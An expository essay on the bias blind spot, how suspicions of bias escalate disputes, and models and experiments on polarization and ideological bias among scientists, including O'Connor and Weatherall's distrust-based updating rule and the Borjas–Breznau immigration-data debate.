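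A colleague suspected of bias can't clear himself by describing his thoughts, because people trust their own introspection but check other people's reports of theirs against circumstantial evidence. If someone's conclusion matches his earlier beliefs or his obvious interests, they assume these influenced it. This is often a sensible way to judge, and people would learn more about themselves if they applied it to their own conclusions.

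Pronin told Princeton University's *Taking a deeper look at how people relate to each other* (2009), "I know my thoughts, but you do not." Her own review shows that this is only part of the explanation. In studies she cites, people still had a blind spot when they had detailed access to another person's thoughts. They also said that inner thoughts were better evidence about their own bias than about someone else's.

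Vanity is an alternative explanation, because most people would rather not be biased. Pronin and colleagues tried to rule it out by adding failings that people eventually notice in themselves, such as procrastination and underestimating how long a task will take. Students did not claim to be better than their classmates at avoiding these. For the airport survey, six raters judged how aware people become of each bias and how badly it reflects on them. Travellers claimed to be less prone than others to the biases that people rarely notice, but these were often the most embarrassing ones. Across 16 biases, their claimed advantage correlated more strongly with how badly a bias reflects on someone (0.70) than with how aware people become of it (−0.42). These results fit vanity at least as well as introspection, and Pronin and colleagues conclude that the two work together.

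The title of *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) lists cognitive sophistication and conversational processes as possible causes, in addition to introspection. If cognitive sophistication plays a role, some people who say they are less biased than average may be right. Conversational processes may play a role because people asked to rate themselves and then others may assume that the questioner expects two different answers. This last explanation would apply less to scientists who call a rival biased without being asked.

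### From disagreement to conflict

Seeing an opponent as biased can change how people treat him. Kennedy and Pronin (2008) studied this in three steps in *When disagreement gets ugly*.

Kennedy and Pronin first asked whether disagreement makes people see bias. As Princeton University describes the experiments, some students read an invented interview with a college president about affirmative action, and others read two fictitious students' opinions of a proposed grading policy. The more a student disagreed with an opinion, the more bias the student saw in the person who held it. According to Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases*, they also made the president's position more moderate for some readers and more extreme for others, but this had no significant effect on how biased she seemed. Her perceived bias depended instead on how far her opinion was from the reader's own.

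The next study examined how people respond to an opponent they think is biased. Participants imagined dealing with a US senator who opposed them on a policy they cared about. They read a psychological profile that described the senator as either prone to biased judgment or relatively objective. Nearly all participants preferred cooperative tactics, such as listening carefully to each of the senator's points, to competitive ones, such as attacking the senator's credibility. But this preference was weaker among those who had read that the senator was prone to bias. The senator opposed participants in both groups, so disagreement alone cannot explain the difference.

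Kennedy and Pronin then looked at how people respond to such tactics. Participants thought an opponent who used competitive tactics was more biased and unreasonable than one who cooperated. They were also less hopeful of settling the disagreement and more inclined to respond aggressively when the opponent was competitive.

Together, the three results describe a loop that Kennedy and Pronin call the bias-perception conflict spiral. When two people disagree, one decides that the other is biased and attacks his credibility. The other takes the attack as a sign of bias and attacks in return, which seems to confirm the first person's suspicion.

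People have some reason to stop showing evidence to opponents who they think won't consider it. They are also sometimes right to infer bias from an attack. Wilson took his critics' letter as proof of partisanship, and the letter was partly political. But an attack is poor evidence that the attacker was biased before the dispute, because it may be retaliation.

The experiments tested the links separately, mostly with invented opponents, so they make the spiral plausible but don't show how often real disputes follow it. Pronin's review reports that people who learned to think of suicide terrorists as biased favoured bombing them, while those who learned to think of them as objective favoured negotiation. It also reports that negotiators who thought their opponent was biased competed harder, even when they lost money or some other advantage by doing so.

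People also explain a rival's hostility differently from their own. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) asked American Democrats and Republicans, as well as Israelis and Palestinians, why each side took part in their conflict. Participants said their own side was motivated more by love of its own group than by hatred of the other, and said the reverse about the other side. This pattern, called the motive attribution asymmetry, shrank when the psychologists offered Democrats and Republicans money for accurate answers about the other party, so at least some participants could judge the other party more accurately when they had a reason to try.

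Researchers might show the same asymmetry, seeing their own harsh letter as a defence of the public and a rival's harsh reply as malice. This is a guess, because parties and nations at war have much more to fight about than most researchers do.

Avoiding opponents can preserve such beliefs. Robbennolt, in *Political Polarization* (2023), cites a study in which people with strong opinions rated discussing policy with opponents as more unpleasant than a visit to the dentist. People who avoid these discussions have to guess what the other side thinks. In an experiment that Pronin reviews, partisans in the affirmative action debate became more interested in negotiating after they saw their adversaries' actual answers instead of relying on assumptions about them. Contact may therefore help in a way that sharing data does not, if people learn what their rivals believe as well as what they have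 read.

Robbennolt also points out that taking a position can become a way of showing loyalty to a group. When that happens, people who attribute the position to loyalty are right.

### Whether scientists are any different

Most participants in these experiments were students, and none of the experiments asked scientists how biased their rivals were. The best evidence that scientists do something similar comes from Gilbert and Mulkay's interviews with biochemists. Jonathan Koehler did study scientists experimentally, but he looked at how they judge evidence that conflicts with their beliefs, not how they judge the people who produce it.

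Doctors too have scientific training, but their training evidently does not remove the blind spot, at least for gifts. Pronin cites research showing that doctors recognize the influence of drug-company gifts on other doctors but think that they themselves resist it.

Expertise can still protect people from bias within their own work. Temple Law describes a study in which 253 sitting judges and 800 members of the public disagreed along cultural lines about climate change and the legalization of marijuana. Participants then worked on problems of statutory interpretation. The public's answers varied with their cultural values, but those of the judges and of 217 lawyers did not. The answers of 284 law students showed only slightly less cultural bias than the public's. Professional experience may explain the difference, although people who think like judges may also be more likely to become judges.

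By analogy, a scientist with strong politics might analyse data in her own field without letting her politics affect the result. A rival who inferred bias from her politics would then be wrong. The study did not test whether judges would recognize each other's impartiality. The protection against political bias might also be weaker in a field like human sociobiology, where the professional question is itself politically divisive.

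Simply warning people about a bias does little to correct it. In the studies in *I AM Being Fair* (Frantz, 2006), participants who judged who was right in a conflict thought their own view was fair and that people who disagreed were unfair and biased. In the second study, Frantz got participants to favour someone they liked, but they said that liking had not influenced them. In the third, she explained this bias to participants and asked them to correct for it. They failed, even though her aim was obvious from the experiment.

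Teaching people how little introspection can reveal about bias has worked better. Pronin reports that people who learned this no longer showed a blind spot. She left open whether they would then correct their biases, which is much harder than admitting to them. A researcher could also apply the lesson only to his rivals, by telling them that their sincerity is no proof that they are unbiased.

In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Psychology*, Pronin recommends limiting people's exposure to information that might bias them, as orchestras do when they have musicians audition behind a screen. Journals can do something similar by removing authors' names before sending papers to referees, so that referees don't judge a paper by the camp it came from. In a small field, though, the references may still reveal the camp.

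## How distrust of a rival's evidence divides a community

Removing authors' names from papers makes a difference only if referees judge evidence partly by who produced it. If scientists do judge it that way, and trust colleagues' data less the more they disagree with them, they might stay divided even if they share all their results. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) used computer simulations in *Scientific Polarization* to find out when this would happen.

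### The dispute over chronic Lyme disease

The philosophers of science O'Connor and Weatherall had in mind a real dispute over Lyme disease, an infection that is spread by ticks and treatable with antibiotics. The rheumatologist Allen Steere identified the disease in the mid-1970s. By the early 1990s he worried that doctors were diagnosing Lyme in patients who had something else and giving them harmful and unnecessary courses of antibiotics. He began to argue for more careful diagnosis, and angry patients sent him death threats.

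Most physicians agree with Steere. They think patients who stay ill after treatment are suffering from damage the infection has done or from another illness, such as fibromyalgia. They cite randomized trials in which long courses of antibiotics did not help. A minority, known as "Lyme-literate" physicians, believe the infection itself can persist, and cite studies in which macaques still tested positive after intensive treatment. According to O'Connor and Weatherall, the majority regard the minority as quacks, while the minority think industry interests have swayed Steere and his collaborators. These charges concern incompetence and self-interest more than ideology, but they similarly lead each side to discount what the other publishes.

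Yet physicians on both sides treat Lyme patients, read the same articles and seem to want their patients to recover. One would expect their beliefs to converge.

### The updating rule

In the model, which builds on earlier work by the economists Bala and Goyal, every scientist chooses between two options. Everyone knows that option A succeeds half the time. Option B is slightly better, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each scientist starts with a random credence, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely she thinks it is that B is better. In each round, scientists with a credence of at least 0.5 try B several times. The others use A, which yields no new information because its success rate is already known. Everyone sees all the results.

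If the scientists trust all the results, they always end up agreeing, usually on B. Sometimes B happens to produce a run of bad results, so everyone gives up on it and nobody tests it again.

O'Connor and Weatherall then add distrust. Suppose Ian tells Jill that he observed some evidence E. Let *d* be the distance between their credences, and let *m* be a number that sets how quickly distrust grows with distance. Jill's credence that E really occurred is

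P_f(E) = 1 − min(1, *d*·*m*) × (1 − P_i(E))

where P_i(E) is how probable she thought E was before Ian spoke. If they agree completely, *d* is 0 and she is certain of his evidence. Once *d*·*m* reaches 1, P_f(E) equals P_i(E), and his report makes no difference to her.

Jill then applies Jeffrey conditioning, a rule for learning from evidence that one is unsure of. If H is the hypothesis that B is better, her new credence is

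P_f(H) = P_i(H | E) × P_f(E) + P_i(H | not E) × P_f(not E)

This is an average of what she would believe if E had occurred and what she would believe if it had not, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Combining the two formulas gives a simpler one. Write *k* for *d*·*m*, or for 1 if *d*·*m* is larger than 1. Then

new credence = (1 − *k*) × (credence under full trust) + *k* × (old credence)

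So if *k* is 0.7, Jill moves only 30 per cent of the way from her old credence to the one she would have if she trusted Ian.

### A worked example

Suppose B succeeds 60 per cent of the time if it is the better option and 40 per cent if it is the worse one. Jill's credence that B is better is 0.2, and Ian's is 0.9. Ian reports six successes in ten trials of B. This result is 2.25 times as likely if B is better, so if Jill fully trusted his report, her odds would rise from 1:4 to 2.25:4, and her credence to 0.36.

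The distance between their credences is 0.7. If *m* is 1, *k* is also 0.7, and Jill's new credence is 0.3 × 0.36 + 0.7 × 0.2, or about 0.25. The longer formulas give the same answer. Jill thought beforehand that there was a 14 per cent chance of exactly six successes, and after Ian's report she is only 40 per cent sure that he got them. If *m* is about 1.43 or more, *k* is 1 and she stays at 0.2. Further reports of six successes in ten from Ian would not change her mind either, unless his credence or hers changed for some other reason.

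Now let *m* be 2, so that Jill ignores Ian, and suppose an undecided colleague with a credence of 0.5 reports the same result. The colleague's credence is only 0.3 away from Jill's, and hers moves to 0.26. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest using this effect in the Lyme dispute. A group of independent researchers could review the evidence, and physicians who distrust the other side might still trust the reviewers.

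In a harsher version of the model, Jill suspects that people who disagree with her strongly are trying to mislead her, so she becomes less confident in whatever their evidence supports. When *m* is 2, Ian's favourable report would lower her credence from 0.2 to about 0.17.

O'Connor and Weatherall think Jill's rule is understandable, though they do not claim it is strictly rational. She wants to know whether Ian is a reliable researcher. Her best evidence is whether he has been right before, which she can judge only by her own beliefs.

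### When the camps become permanent

O'Connor and Weatherall simulated communities of two to 20 scientists, with values of *m* from 0 to 3, and ran each combination of settings a thousand times. In the version where scientists merely ignore people they distrust, half of all runs ended in polarization, 40 per cent in agreement on B and 10 per cent in agreement on A. They warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because they depend on the choice of settings. They also counted a run as polarized if even one scientist disagreed with the rest, so the 50 per cent includes many communities that were not split into two sizable camps.

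When *m* is 1, the scientists always agree in the end, though it takes two or three times as long as with full trust. They agree because nobody is ever far enough from a colleague to ignore them completely. When *m* is 1.1, a scientist with a credence of 0.04 ignores one with a credence of 0.99, and a permanent split becomes possible. As *m* increases further, splits become common and more scientists end up with the false belief. If trust is low enough, nearly every community splits, even when B is far better than A.

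O'Connor and Weatherall tried several other formulas for distrust and got similar results, as long as trust fell to zero beyond some distance. If a little influence always remained, the community eventually agreed, although this could take so long that the split was effectively permanent.

A scientist who thinks a rival is biased may still give some weight to the rival's results, whereas one who thinks the rival's work isn't science gives them no weight, whatever they are. In the model, even a little weight is enough for the two to agree eventually. The simulated scientists don't accuse each other of being biased or unscientific, so the comparison is only an analogy.

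Small differences in belief can grow into large ones. In an example from the paper, two scientists start with confidence in B of 0.6 and 0.3. The more confident one tests B, gets seven successes in ten, and rises to 0.88. The other rises only to 0.45, instead of the 0.68 she would have reached with full trust, because she discounts the report. Both have moved towards the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 0.3 to 0.43, so she will discount the next report more heavily. If she still gets past 0.5, she will start testing B herself, and she trusts her own data completely. If the gap becomes too wide before then, she will ignore her colleague's reports altogether.

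Most earlier models of polarization had people copy the opinions of others who already thought like them, and no opinion was truer than another. In one of those models, everyone eventually found the truth if each person felt even a slight pull towards it. O'Connor and Weatherall showed that a community can stay divided even when every member wants the truth, can test for it and reports honestly. A lasting split therefore does not prove that anyone is dishonest, incompetent or ideological.

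The Lyme dispute may not have arisen this way. The simulated scientists are all equally reliable, so their distrust is always a mistake. Real sources are sometimes dishonest, as the tobacco industry's research committee was in the 1950s, and a community can then benefit from being able to ignore them. The model is also one-sided, because scientists who prefer A never produce evidence about B. In the Lyme dispute, both sides have studies to cite, and each has to explain away the other's.

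A dispute may also involve several questions at once. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) applies the same rule about distance to scientists with more than one belief, to study how polarized beliefs can come to correlate. Researchers' views on separate questions might go together because the researchers have spent years trusting the same colleagues, though an outsider may conclude that an ideology connects those views.

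### Learning to trust people who share one's bias

O'Connor and Weatherall assume that scientists distrust people who disagree with them. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, use a model of partisans and the news media to explain how people might learn to do so. A reader faces a long series of questions, such as how well masks prevent disease or how much fraud there was in an election, and never finds out the answers. She forms a rough opinion on each question, from reasoning or experience, and then sees what a source reports. Since she can't check the source against the truth, she trusts it more the more often its reports match her opinions.

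This works well if her opinions are rough but unbiased, because her random errors cancel out over many questions. She also needs some such standard, since Gentzkow and colleagues prove that a reader who trusted nothing in advance could never learn which sources were accurate. Her method fails when her opinions lean slightly towards her party's position and she is certain that they don't, which is an extreme form of the bias blind spot. Their main results hold even if she admits to a very small bias.

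In the simplest version of the model, the reader eventually trusts a source by the amount

trust = α + (*b* / *a*) × β

Here α is the source's accuracy (the correlation between its reports and the truth), and β is its bias (the correlation between its reports and her party's position). Her own opinions have accuracy *a* and bias *b*. If *b* is zero, she trusts the source exactly as much as it deserves.

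Suppose her opinions are not very accurate and slightly biased, with *a* at 0.2 and *b* at 0.1, and that her party is in fact right no more often than its opponents. For three invented sources, the formulas in the paper give these results:

| Source | True accuracy | True bias | Her trust | Bias she sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.6 | none | 0.6 | 0.35 against her party |
| Favours her party | 0.4 | 0.6 for her party | 0.7 | 0.29 for her party |
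| Favours the other party | 0.4 | 0.6 against her party | 0.1 | 0.75 against her party |

A partisan trusts her own party's source more than a neutral one, even though the neutral source is more accurate. She also thinks the neutral source is the more biased of the two. Her opinions tend to favour her party, and because she believes those opinions are unbiased, she concludes that her party is usually closer to the truth. A source that doesn't favour her party therefore seems biased against it.

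The distortion is large because her own judgment is poor. If *a* were 0.8 and *b* stayed at 0.1, her trust in her party's source would be just under 0.48, and she would correctly prefer the neutral source.

Reading more widely may not reduce disagreement. Gentzkow and colleagues consider readers on both sides who can choose among a neutral source and two sources with opposite biases. If the readers are slightly biased and can follow only one source, they all choose the neutral one. If they can follow all three, they combine them into the mixture that best fits their own opinions, and they disagree more. If readers are somewhat more biased, those limited to one source choose a partisan one, and following all three makes them disagree less.

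In an appendix, Gentzkow and colleagues show how such people come to suspect each other's motives. Two people on opposite sides both want decisions that fit the facts. Each assumes that neither of them has biased judgment, and so that they both believe the same facts. If one makes a decision that doesn't fit the facts as the other sees them, the other concludes that a hidden political motive is behind it. Each would conclude this about the other, and both would be wrong, since they have biased judgment but no such motive. But this result depends heavily on each person assuming that the other believes the same facts, and researchers who have argued in print for years know that their rivals don't.

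The model might still apply to some scientists. A doctor who remembers patients improving on long courses of antibiotics could judge journals by those memories, and come to distrust any that reports no benefit. In many fields, though, researchers sometimes learn the right answer, as physicists do when they calibrate a detector, and can judge a source by its record. In the model, researchers never learn the right answers, so it fits fields where predictions are hard to check or take decades to test.

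### Polarization without distrust of the data

Scientists who fully believe each other's data can also become divided if they disagree about what the data mean. Suppose two scientists are comparing a hypothesis H with a rival, and agree that the rival predicts positive results in 70 per cent of tests. Because they make different background assumptions, one thinks H predicts 50 per cent and the other thinks it predicts 80. Both start undecided, then read and believe a report that five out of ten tests were positive. By Bayes' rule, the first scientist's credence in H rises to 0.71 and the second's falls to 0.20. Further reports like this one will move their credences further apart.

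In simulations of larger communities, scientists can correct such differences. Everyone sees and accepts every result. Each scientist then discusses how to interpret the data with colleagues who are close enough to her in both interpretation and belief about H, and adopts the group's average interpretation. The community agrees on the truth more often when scientists tolerate larger differences in the people they talk to.

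Larger experiments sometimes made this agreement less likely. A big batch of data could push scientists' beliefs about H so far apart in one round that they stopped discussing their interpretations. With smaller batches, their beliefs stayed close enough for them to keep talking, and those with a poor interpretation could improve it. Larger experiments had this effect only when scientists were moderately strict about whose interpretations they would consider. Smaller batches could also lead a whole community to agree on the wrong answer, though this was rare.

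Discussion helps in these simulations partly because the scientists' initial interpretations are, on average, close to the correct one. It would not bring this benefit if all the scientists had been trained to misread the data in the same direction. The scientists never discount a rival's results, but they are still somewhat partial, because they are selective about whom they talk to.

The sociobiology dispute was partly like this. Sharing more observations of animals would not have settled Wilson and Lewontin's disagreement about unidentified genes, but discussing explicitly what each of them counted as evidence might have helped.

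An experiment could help show whether distrust of rivals divides an active field or its scientists merely interpret the data differently, though both could be happening at once. Researchers would read identical results under different authors' names and say how much the results changed their minds. Their answers should depend on the name if they distrust rivals, but not if they only interpret the data differently. Published criticism often won't reveal the reason for a disagreement, because a critic with either reason may write that the results do not support the conclusion.

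### Models and data from 2026

Communities can lose more by agreeing on a worse option than by staying divided. *Learning Whom to Trust* (2026) presents simulations of two communities, with 400 members in all, who choose between options while learning whose information to trust. Both communities settled on the best option under one set of conditions and on a worse one under another, and they stayed divided when little influence passed between them. The average loss from not choosing the best option was 450 in the first case, 11,988 in the second and 5,998 in the third. The loss from division was about half the loss from shared error, presumably because one of the divided communities had chosen the best option. Each outcome occurred in all 300 runs of its scenario, but the scenarios were chosen as illustrations, so the results do not indicate how often real communities end up in each state.

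Data on real people are consistent with parts of these models but do not test them. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) reports an experiment in which people rated political statements in the media. The strongest predictor of how much they trusted a statement was whether it matched their own politics, much as Gentzkow and colleagues would expect. But participants also noticed bias on their own side. Liberals gave liberal statements an average trust rating of 5.04 when the wording showed little bias and 4.12 when it showed a lot. The experiment did not examine how scientists judge research by their rivals.

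Scientific evidence may also cross political lines more easily than other material. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (2026) reports that think tanks tend to cite others with similar politics, but that this tendency was weaker in citations involving scientific evidence, and weaker still when the science was highly cited. The pattern held across many policy areas and scientific fields. It could mean that partisans trust good science whoever uses it, or that authors who use science were less partisan to begin with.

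A direct test of O'Connor and Weatherall's rule would have to measure how much a result changes a scientist's mind and how far her beliefs are from those of the person who reported it. Citation records don't show either, and neither do co-authorship records, including those of AI researchers. A scientist may cite a rival's paper only to dismiss it, or be persuaded by someone she has never worked with.

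## Whether charges of ideological motive are accurate

Unlike the honest scientists in O'Connor and Weatherall's simulations, real researchers sometimes let politics influence their work, so a charge of ideological motive may be accurate. Accusers usually make three claims at once, each of which needs its own evidence: that the rival has a political motive, that this motive caused the rival's belief, and that the belief is unsupported.

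### Why a motive does not refute a belief

Suppose a labour economist named Adler reports that a minimum wage rise caused no job losses, and someone then finds a letter in which she promised the campaign for the minimum wage that result before she opened the payroll file. The letter proves that she had a motive and is strong evidence that the motive caused her conclusion. But if an independent researcher counts the jobs in the payroll records and also finds no loss, her conclusion is well supported, whatever led her to it. Anyone who infers from the letter alone that she is wrong commits the genetic fallacy, the error of judging a belief false or unsupported because of how someone came to hold it.

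The letter should still change how far people rely on Adler's word. Suppose she also reports that most employers told her in confidence that they had kept all their staff, and nobody else can see her notes. An impartial interviewer might report this 90 per cent of the time if there were no job losses and 20 per cent of the time if there were some. The report would then be 4.5 times as likely if there were no losses, and it would raise an undecided reader's confidence that there were none from 50 to 82 per cent. If Adler would report the same thing 95 per cent of the time if there were no losses and 80 per cent of the time if there were some, the reader's confidence should rise only from 50 to 54 per cent. Her motive is a reason to give her report little weight, but it is not evidence that there were losses.

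Even if a researcher had an ideological motive, her data still count as evidence when others can check them and can see what she left out. An economist who tries twenty comparisons and publishes only the one she likes can still share an accurate data file. Proof of an ideological motive is therefore a good reason to ask for the other nineteen comparisons.

Two of Merton's norms of science, as the psychologist MacCoun (1998) summarises them, apply to such a case. Disinterestedness requires investigators to put their biases aside, so Brandt has a legitimate complaint about the letter. Universalism requires people to judge work without regard to the investigator's personal attributes, so if Brandt rejects the payroll study because of the investigator's politics, he breaks a norm too.

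### Mannheim's paradox

The claim that all thinking about society reflects the thinker's social position also applies to itself, a problem known as Mannheim's paradox. If reflecting a social position makes a belief unreliable, then the claim is unreliable too, and if it does not, the claim is not an objection to anyone's beliefs.

Mannheim answered the paradox by distinguishing relationism from relativism. Two people on opposite sides of a mountain see different outlines, but both see the mountain, and each can work out what the other sees. Similarly, he thought, tracing a belief to a social position shows that it may be partial and suggests what the believer may have overlooked. It does not show that the belief is false, and it cannot replace examining the facts. He also hoped that intellectuals could combine the partial views, because they came from different classes and shared an education.

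His distinction is useful because it turns "you think that because of your politics" into a question about what the other person has missed, one that the accuser can also ask about himself. His hope for intellectuals is harder to accept, since they too have jobs, funders and friends. In a scientific dispute, both camps are made up of educated people who think of themselves as unattached.

### Elga on why opponents are not peers

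People may also refuse to treat an opponent as an equal without suspecting any ulterior motive. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they are equally well informed about it and equally likely to be right. If two friends who are peers in this sense add up a restaurant bill in their heads and get different totals, both should become less sure of their answers. If the same holds for long scientific disputes, most participants should be undecided.

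In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), the philosopher Adam Elga accepts that one should give a peer's view equal weight, but denies that this requires suspending judgment on most controversial questions. His example is two women who disagree about abortion and about related questions, such as whether human beings have souls. Because each thinks the other is wrong about most of these related questions, each has reason to think the other is less likely to be right about abortion, and so neither counts the other as a peer.

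Brandt and Adler could reason in the same way. Suppose they give opposite answers to four yes-or-no questions about labour markets, and Brandt is 90 per cent sure of each of his. He expects to get 3.6 right and Adler to get 0.4. If he trusts that estimate, he would be foolish to treat her as his equal on the minimum wage. Adler, if she is as sure of her answers, can make the same calculation about him.

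The obvious objection is that this is circular, because Brandt judges Adler's answers by his own. Elga does not let him use the disputed question to judge Adler's reliability, and the allied questions are just as disputed. A defender of Elga can reply that if Brandt set aside everything he and Adler disagree about, he might have nothing left to judge her by. That may be true of abortion, but in science there is usually other evidence, such as whether her predictions came true and whether independent researchers can reproduce her figures, which Brandt can check without relying on his own view of labour markets.

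Elga's argument explains how two sincere people can each stop treating the other as an equal. It gives neither of them grounds to accuse the other of ideology, because Brandt can infer from the calculation that Adler is often wrong, but not why.

### Politics and views on heredity

The psychologist Nicholas Pastore made an early count of scientists' politics in *The Nature-Nurture Controversy* (1949). He classified 24 prominent British and American scientists from the first decades of the twentieth century by their politics and by whether they attributed human differences mainly to heredity or to environment. Eleven of the 12 conservatives stressed heredity, and 11 of the 12 liberals and radicals stressed environment. The exceptions were Lewis Terman, a liberal who developed intelligence tests and stressed heredity, and the behaviourist John B. Watson, a conservative who stressed environment.

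If politics and scientific views were unrelated, a division at least this lopsided would occur about once in 9,000 tries. But Pastore chose the scientists and classified them himself, and people who write about both politics and heredity may not be typical of their colleagues. The count also can't show whether the political or the scientific views came first. A scientist might doubt the value of social reform because he believes that heredity matters most. Since the pattern is equally strong in both groups, neither can use it as an argument against the other.

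The historian of science Jonathan Harwood looked for other explanations in his study of the race and intelligence dispute, which began in 1969 when the educational psychologist Arthur Jensen suggested that genes might explain part of the gap in average IQ scores between black and white Americans. Harwood published a part on professional factors in 1976 and a part on factors outside the profession in 1977. Starting with professional factors was sensible, since their training may lead a geneticist and a sociologist to read the same scores differently. His study was interpretive and does not quantify the influence of politics.

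### Are evolutionary researchers conservative?

Some anthropologists continued to call evolutionary studies of human behaviour right-wing long after the sociobiology dispute. *How Conservative Are Evolutionary Anthropologists?* (Lyle and Smith, 2012) collects examples. One critic, Turner, wrote in 2005 that sociobiologists' account of human social structure was scientifically indefensible, and that their defence of it as science "must therefore be understood as a manifestation of ideology". Like the biochemists, he first decided that his opponents were wrong and then proposed a cause for their error.

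A survey can test whether the accused are conservative. After the 2004 US presidential election, Joshua Tybur, Geoffrey Miller and Steven Gangestad surveyed 168 psychology graduate students, of whom 31 took an evolutionary approach. These 31 were much less conservative than the American public and no more conservative than the other 137 students, though a group of 31 is too small to rule out a modest difference between the two groups of students.

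Lyle and Smith repeated the test with 271 graduate students in anthropology just before the 2008 election. Of the 86 students with an evolutionary orientation, 88 per cent supported Barack Obama, compared with 65 per cent of Americans with a postgraduate degree. In the same group, 2.4 per cent identified with the Republican Party, compared with 28 per cent of the public. On questions about individual rights, the evolutionary students gave liberal answers 92.0 per cent of the time, and the other students did so 90.5 per cent of the time.

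The two groups of students differed clearly on only three of the 15 questions. The evolutionary students supported separating church and state more strongly than the others did. They supported raising the minimum wage less strongly, at 1.42 on a scale from −3 to +3 compared with 2.04 for the others, and were slightly less opposed to privatising social security. The two economic differences were small and in the direction the critics would expect, among students who were nearly all on the left.

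Only about a quarter of the students who received the invitation took part, and a survey of students in 2008 is weak evidence about professors in 1975. In both surveys, the researchers belonged to the accused field, so they had a stake in the answer, though anyone can repeat the survey. Lyle and Smith added that they had not tested whether conservatives could use evolutionary research.

Defenders of evolutionary psychology have in turn accused its critics of ideological motives. Horowitz (2014) describes the psychologist Steven Pinker's argument that social scientists treated the mind as a blank slate partly because the idea appealed to progressives. According to The Psychologist, David Buss and William von Hippel found that 95 per cent of the social psychologists they surveyed were mostly liberal and left-wing, and suggested that some of them opposed evolutionary psychology for ideological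 reasons. They added that rejecting a caricature of the field had become a way to signal loyalty to political allies.

The 95 per cent figure shows that social psychologists lean left, but not that this is why any of them reject evolutionary psychology. Lyle and Smith's results also cast doubt on the charge, because the students who used evolutionary theory were about as liberal as those who did not. Being on the left cannot by itself explain why some students adopt the theory and others don't, though a particular kind of left-wing commitment might.

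### How beliefs affect the judgment of evidence

Surveys of this kind show at most that a motive exists. To find out whether commitments distort judgment, several researchers have given scientists versions of the same study that report different results. Koehler (1993) tried this with parapsychologists and sceptics in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*. The study was an invented ganzfeld experiment, in which a person in mild sensory isolation tries to identify a picture that someone elsewhere is looking at. The versions varied in whether the safeguards were good or poor and whether the result was positive or negative.

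Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (Ersby, 2013) reports that 38 per cent of the parapsychologists and 30 per cent of the sceptics replied, or about 74 and 39 people. Both groups rated a study more highly when its result agreed with what they already believed. The effect was somewhat larger among the sceptics, but the difference was only marginally significant.

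Koehler found the same tendency in an experiment with graduate students in the sciences, especially among those with strong beliefs. In both studies, the tendency was stronger for general judgments, such as the overall quality of the method, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomization was adequate. A referee who has to answer specific questions may therefore be fairer than one who only gives an overall grade. Koehler also considered whether the raters were unreasonable, since someone with good grounds for doubting telepathy also has grounds for suspecting a hidden flaw in a positive result.

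In two studies, beliefs that were not political seem to have been enough to bias how people judged research. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts that described identical procedures but different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against results that contradicted their own theoretical perspective, and they agreed poorly with one another. More recently, *Bias in the evaluation of psychology studies* found that people with a background in psychology rated a parapsychology abstract more favourably if they held related beliefs, such as a belief in telepathy.

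*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes two other experiments that did involve politics. In a classic experiment by Abramowitz and colleagues, psychologists reviewed a manuscript about students who had occupied a campus building. Left-leaning reviewers rated it significantly higher when it concluded that the activists had better well-being than other students. More recently, Finseraas and colleagues asked Norwegian researchers to judge a fictitious study of relations between majority and minority groups. They thought the same design was better when the study's conclusion had left-liberal implications.

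### Economists and altered names

Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with statements by prominent economists. For each statement, a participant saw a mainstream source, a source outside or at the edge of the mainstream, or no source. Participants agreed significantly less when the source was less mainstream or missing than when it was mainstream. Yet 82 per cent of them said that people should judge a statement only by its content.

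The name must have influenced these economists, but perhaps not through ideology. If agreement falls when a famous name is removed, deference to that person's authority may explain part of the drop. Javdani and Chang point out that the changes in attribution affected economists of different political orientations to different degrees, which deference alone would not predict. They later ran a similar experiment with 2,735 economics students in 10 countries, which LISER's *Are economics students more influenced by source authority than argument substance* discusses as "authority bias". That label is safer than "ideological bias", though both authority and ideology may have influenced the participants.

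### Immigration, one dataset and 71 teams

Researchers are easier to observe judging a colleague's study than conducting their own. Borjas and Breznau tried to measure how researchers' politics affect their results, using data from an earlier experiment by Breznau and others. In it, 158 researchers in 71 teams received the same survey data and the same question, whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, they said whether they wanted tougher or more relaxed immigration laws. The teams estimated 1,253 statistical models, and the effects they found ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Breznau and his colleagues originally concluded that the researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences.

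Borjas and Breznau argue that the original analysis could not have detected an effect of ideology, because it adjusted for the teams' choices of statistical method. If politics affects results through those choices, adjusting for them removes the effect. When they left those choices out and adjusted for discipline, experience and team size, the estimates of pro-immigration teams were 0.085 points higher than those of anti-immigration teams, with a standard error of 0.031. This gap spans the 16th to the 63rd percentile of the adjusted estimates.

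Five design decisions, such as whether to measure immigration by the share of residents born abroad or by yearly net migration, accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations of decisions that tended to give the lowest estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used those that tended to give the highest. Other participants, who rated the designs without knowing the teams or their results, scored the moderate teams highest on average (0.35), followed by the anti-immigration teams (0.03) and the pro-immigration teams (−0.33).

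The effect therefore seemed to occur on both sides, but the evidence is fragile. Without adjustments, the average estimates were 0.014 for the pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for the anti-immigration teams, a gap of only 0.033, and only nine teams were anti-immigration. Borjas and Breznau acknowledged both facts and called their evidence exploratory. They also could not tell whether anyone had consciously looked for an answer they liked.

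Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but rejected the conclusion. They attributed the result to what they called a coding error. Some discipline categories contained only one team, so adjusting for discipline removed any difference between that team and the others, and its results could not affect the estimate for ideology. This effectively excluded 80 results from four teams, and those results contradicted the hypothesis of ideological bias. When Auspurg and Brüderl recoded the categories, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant.

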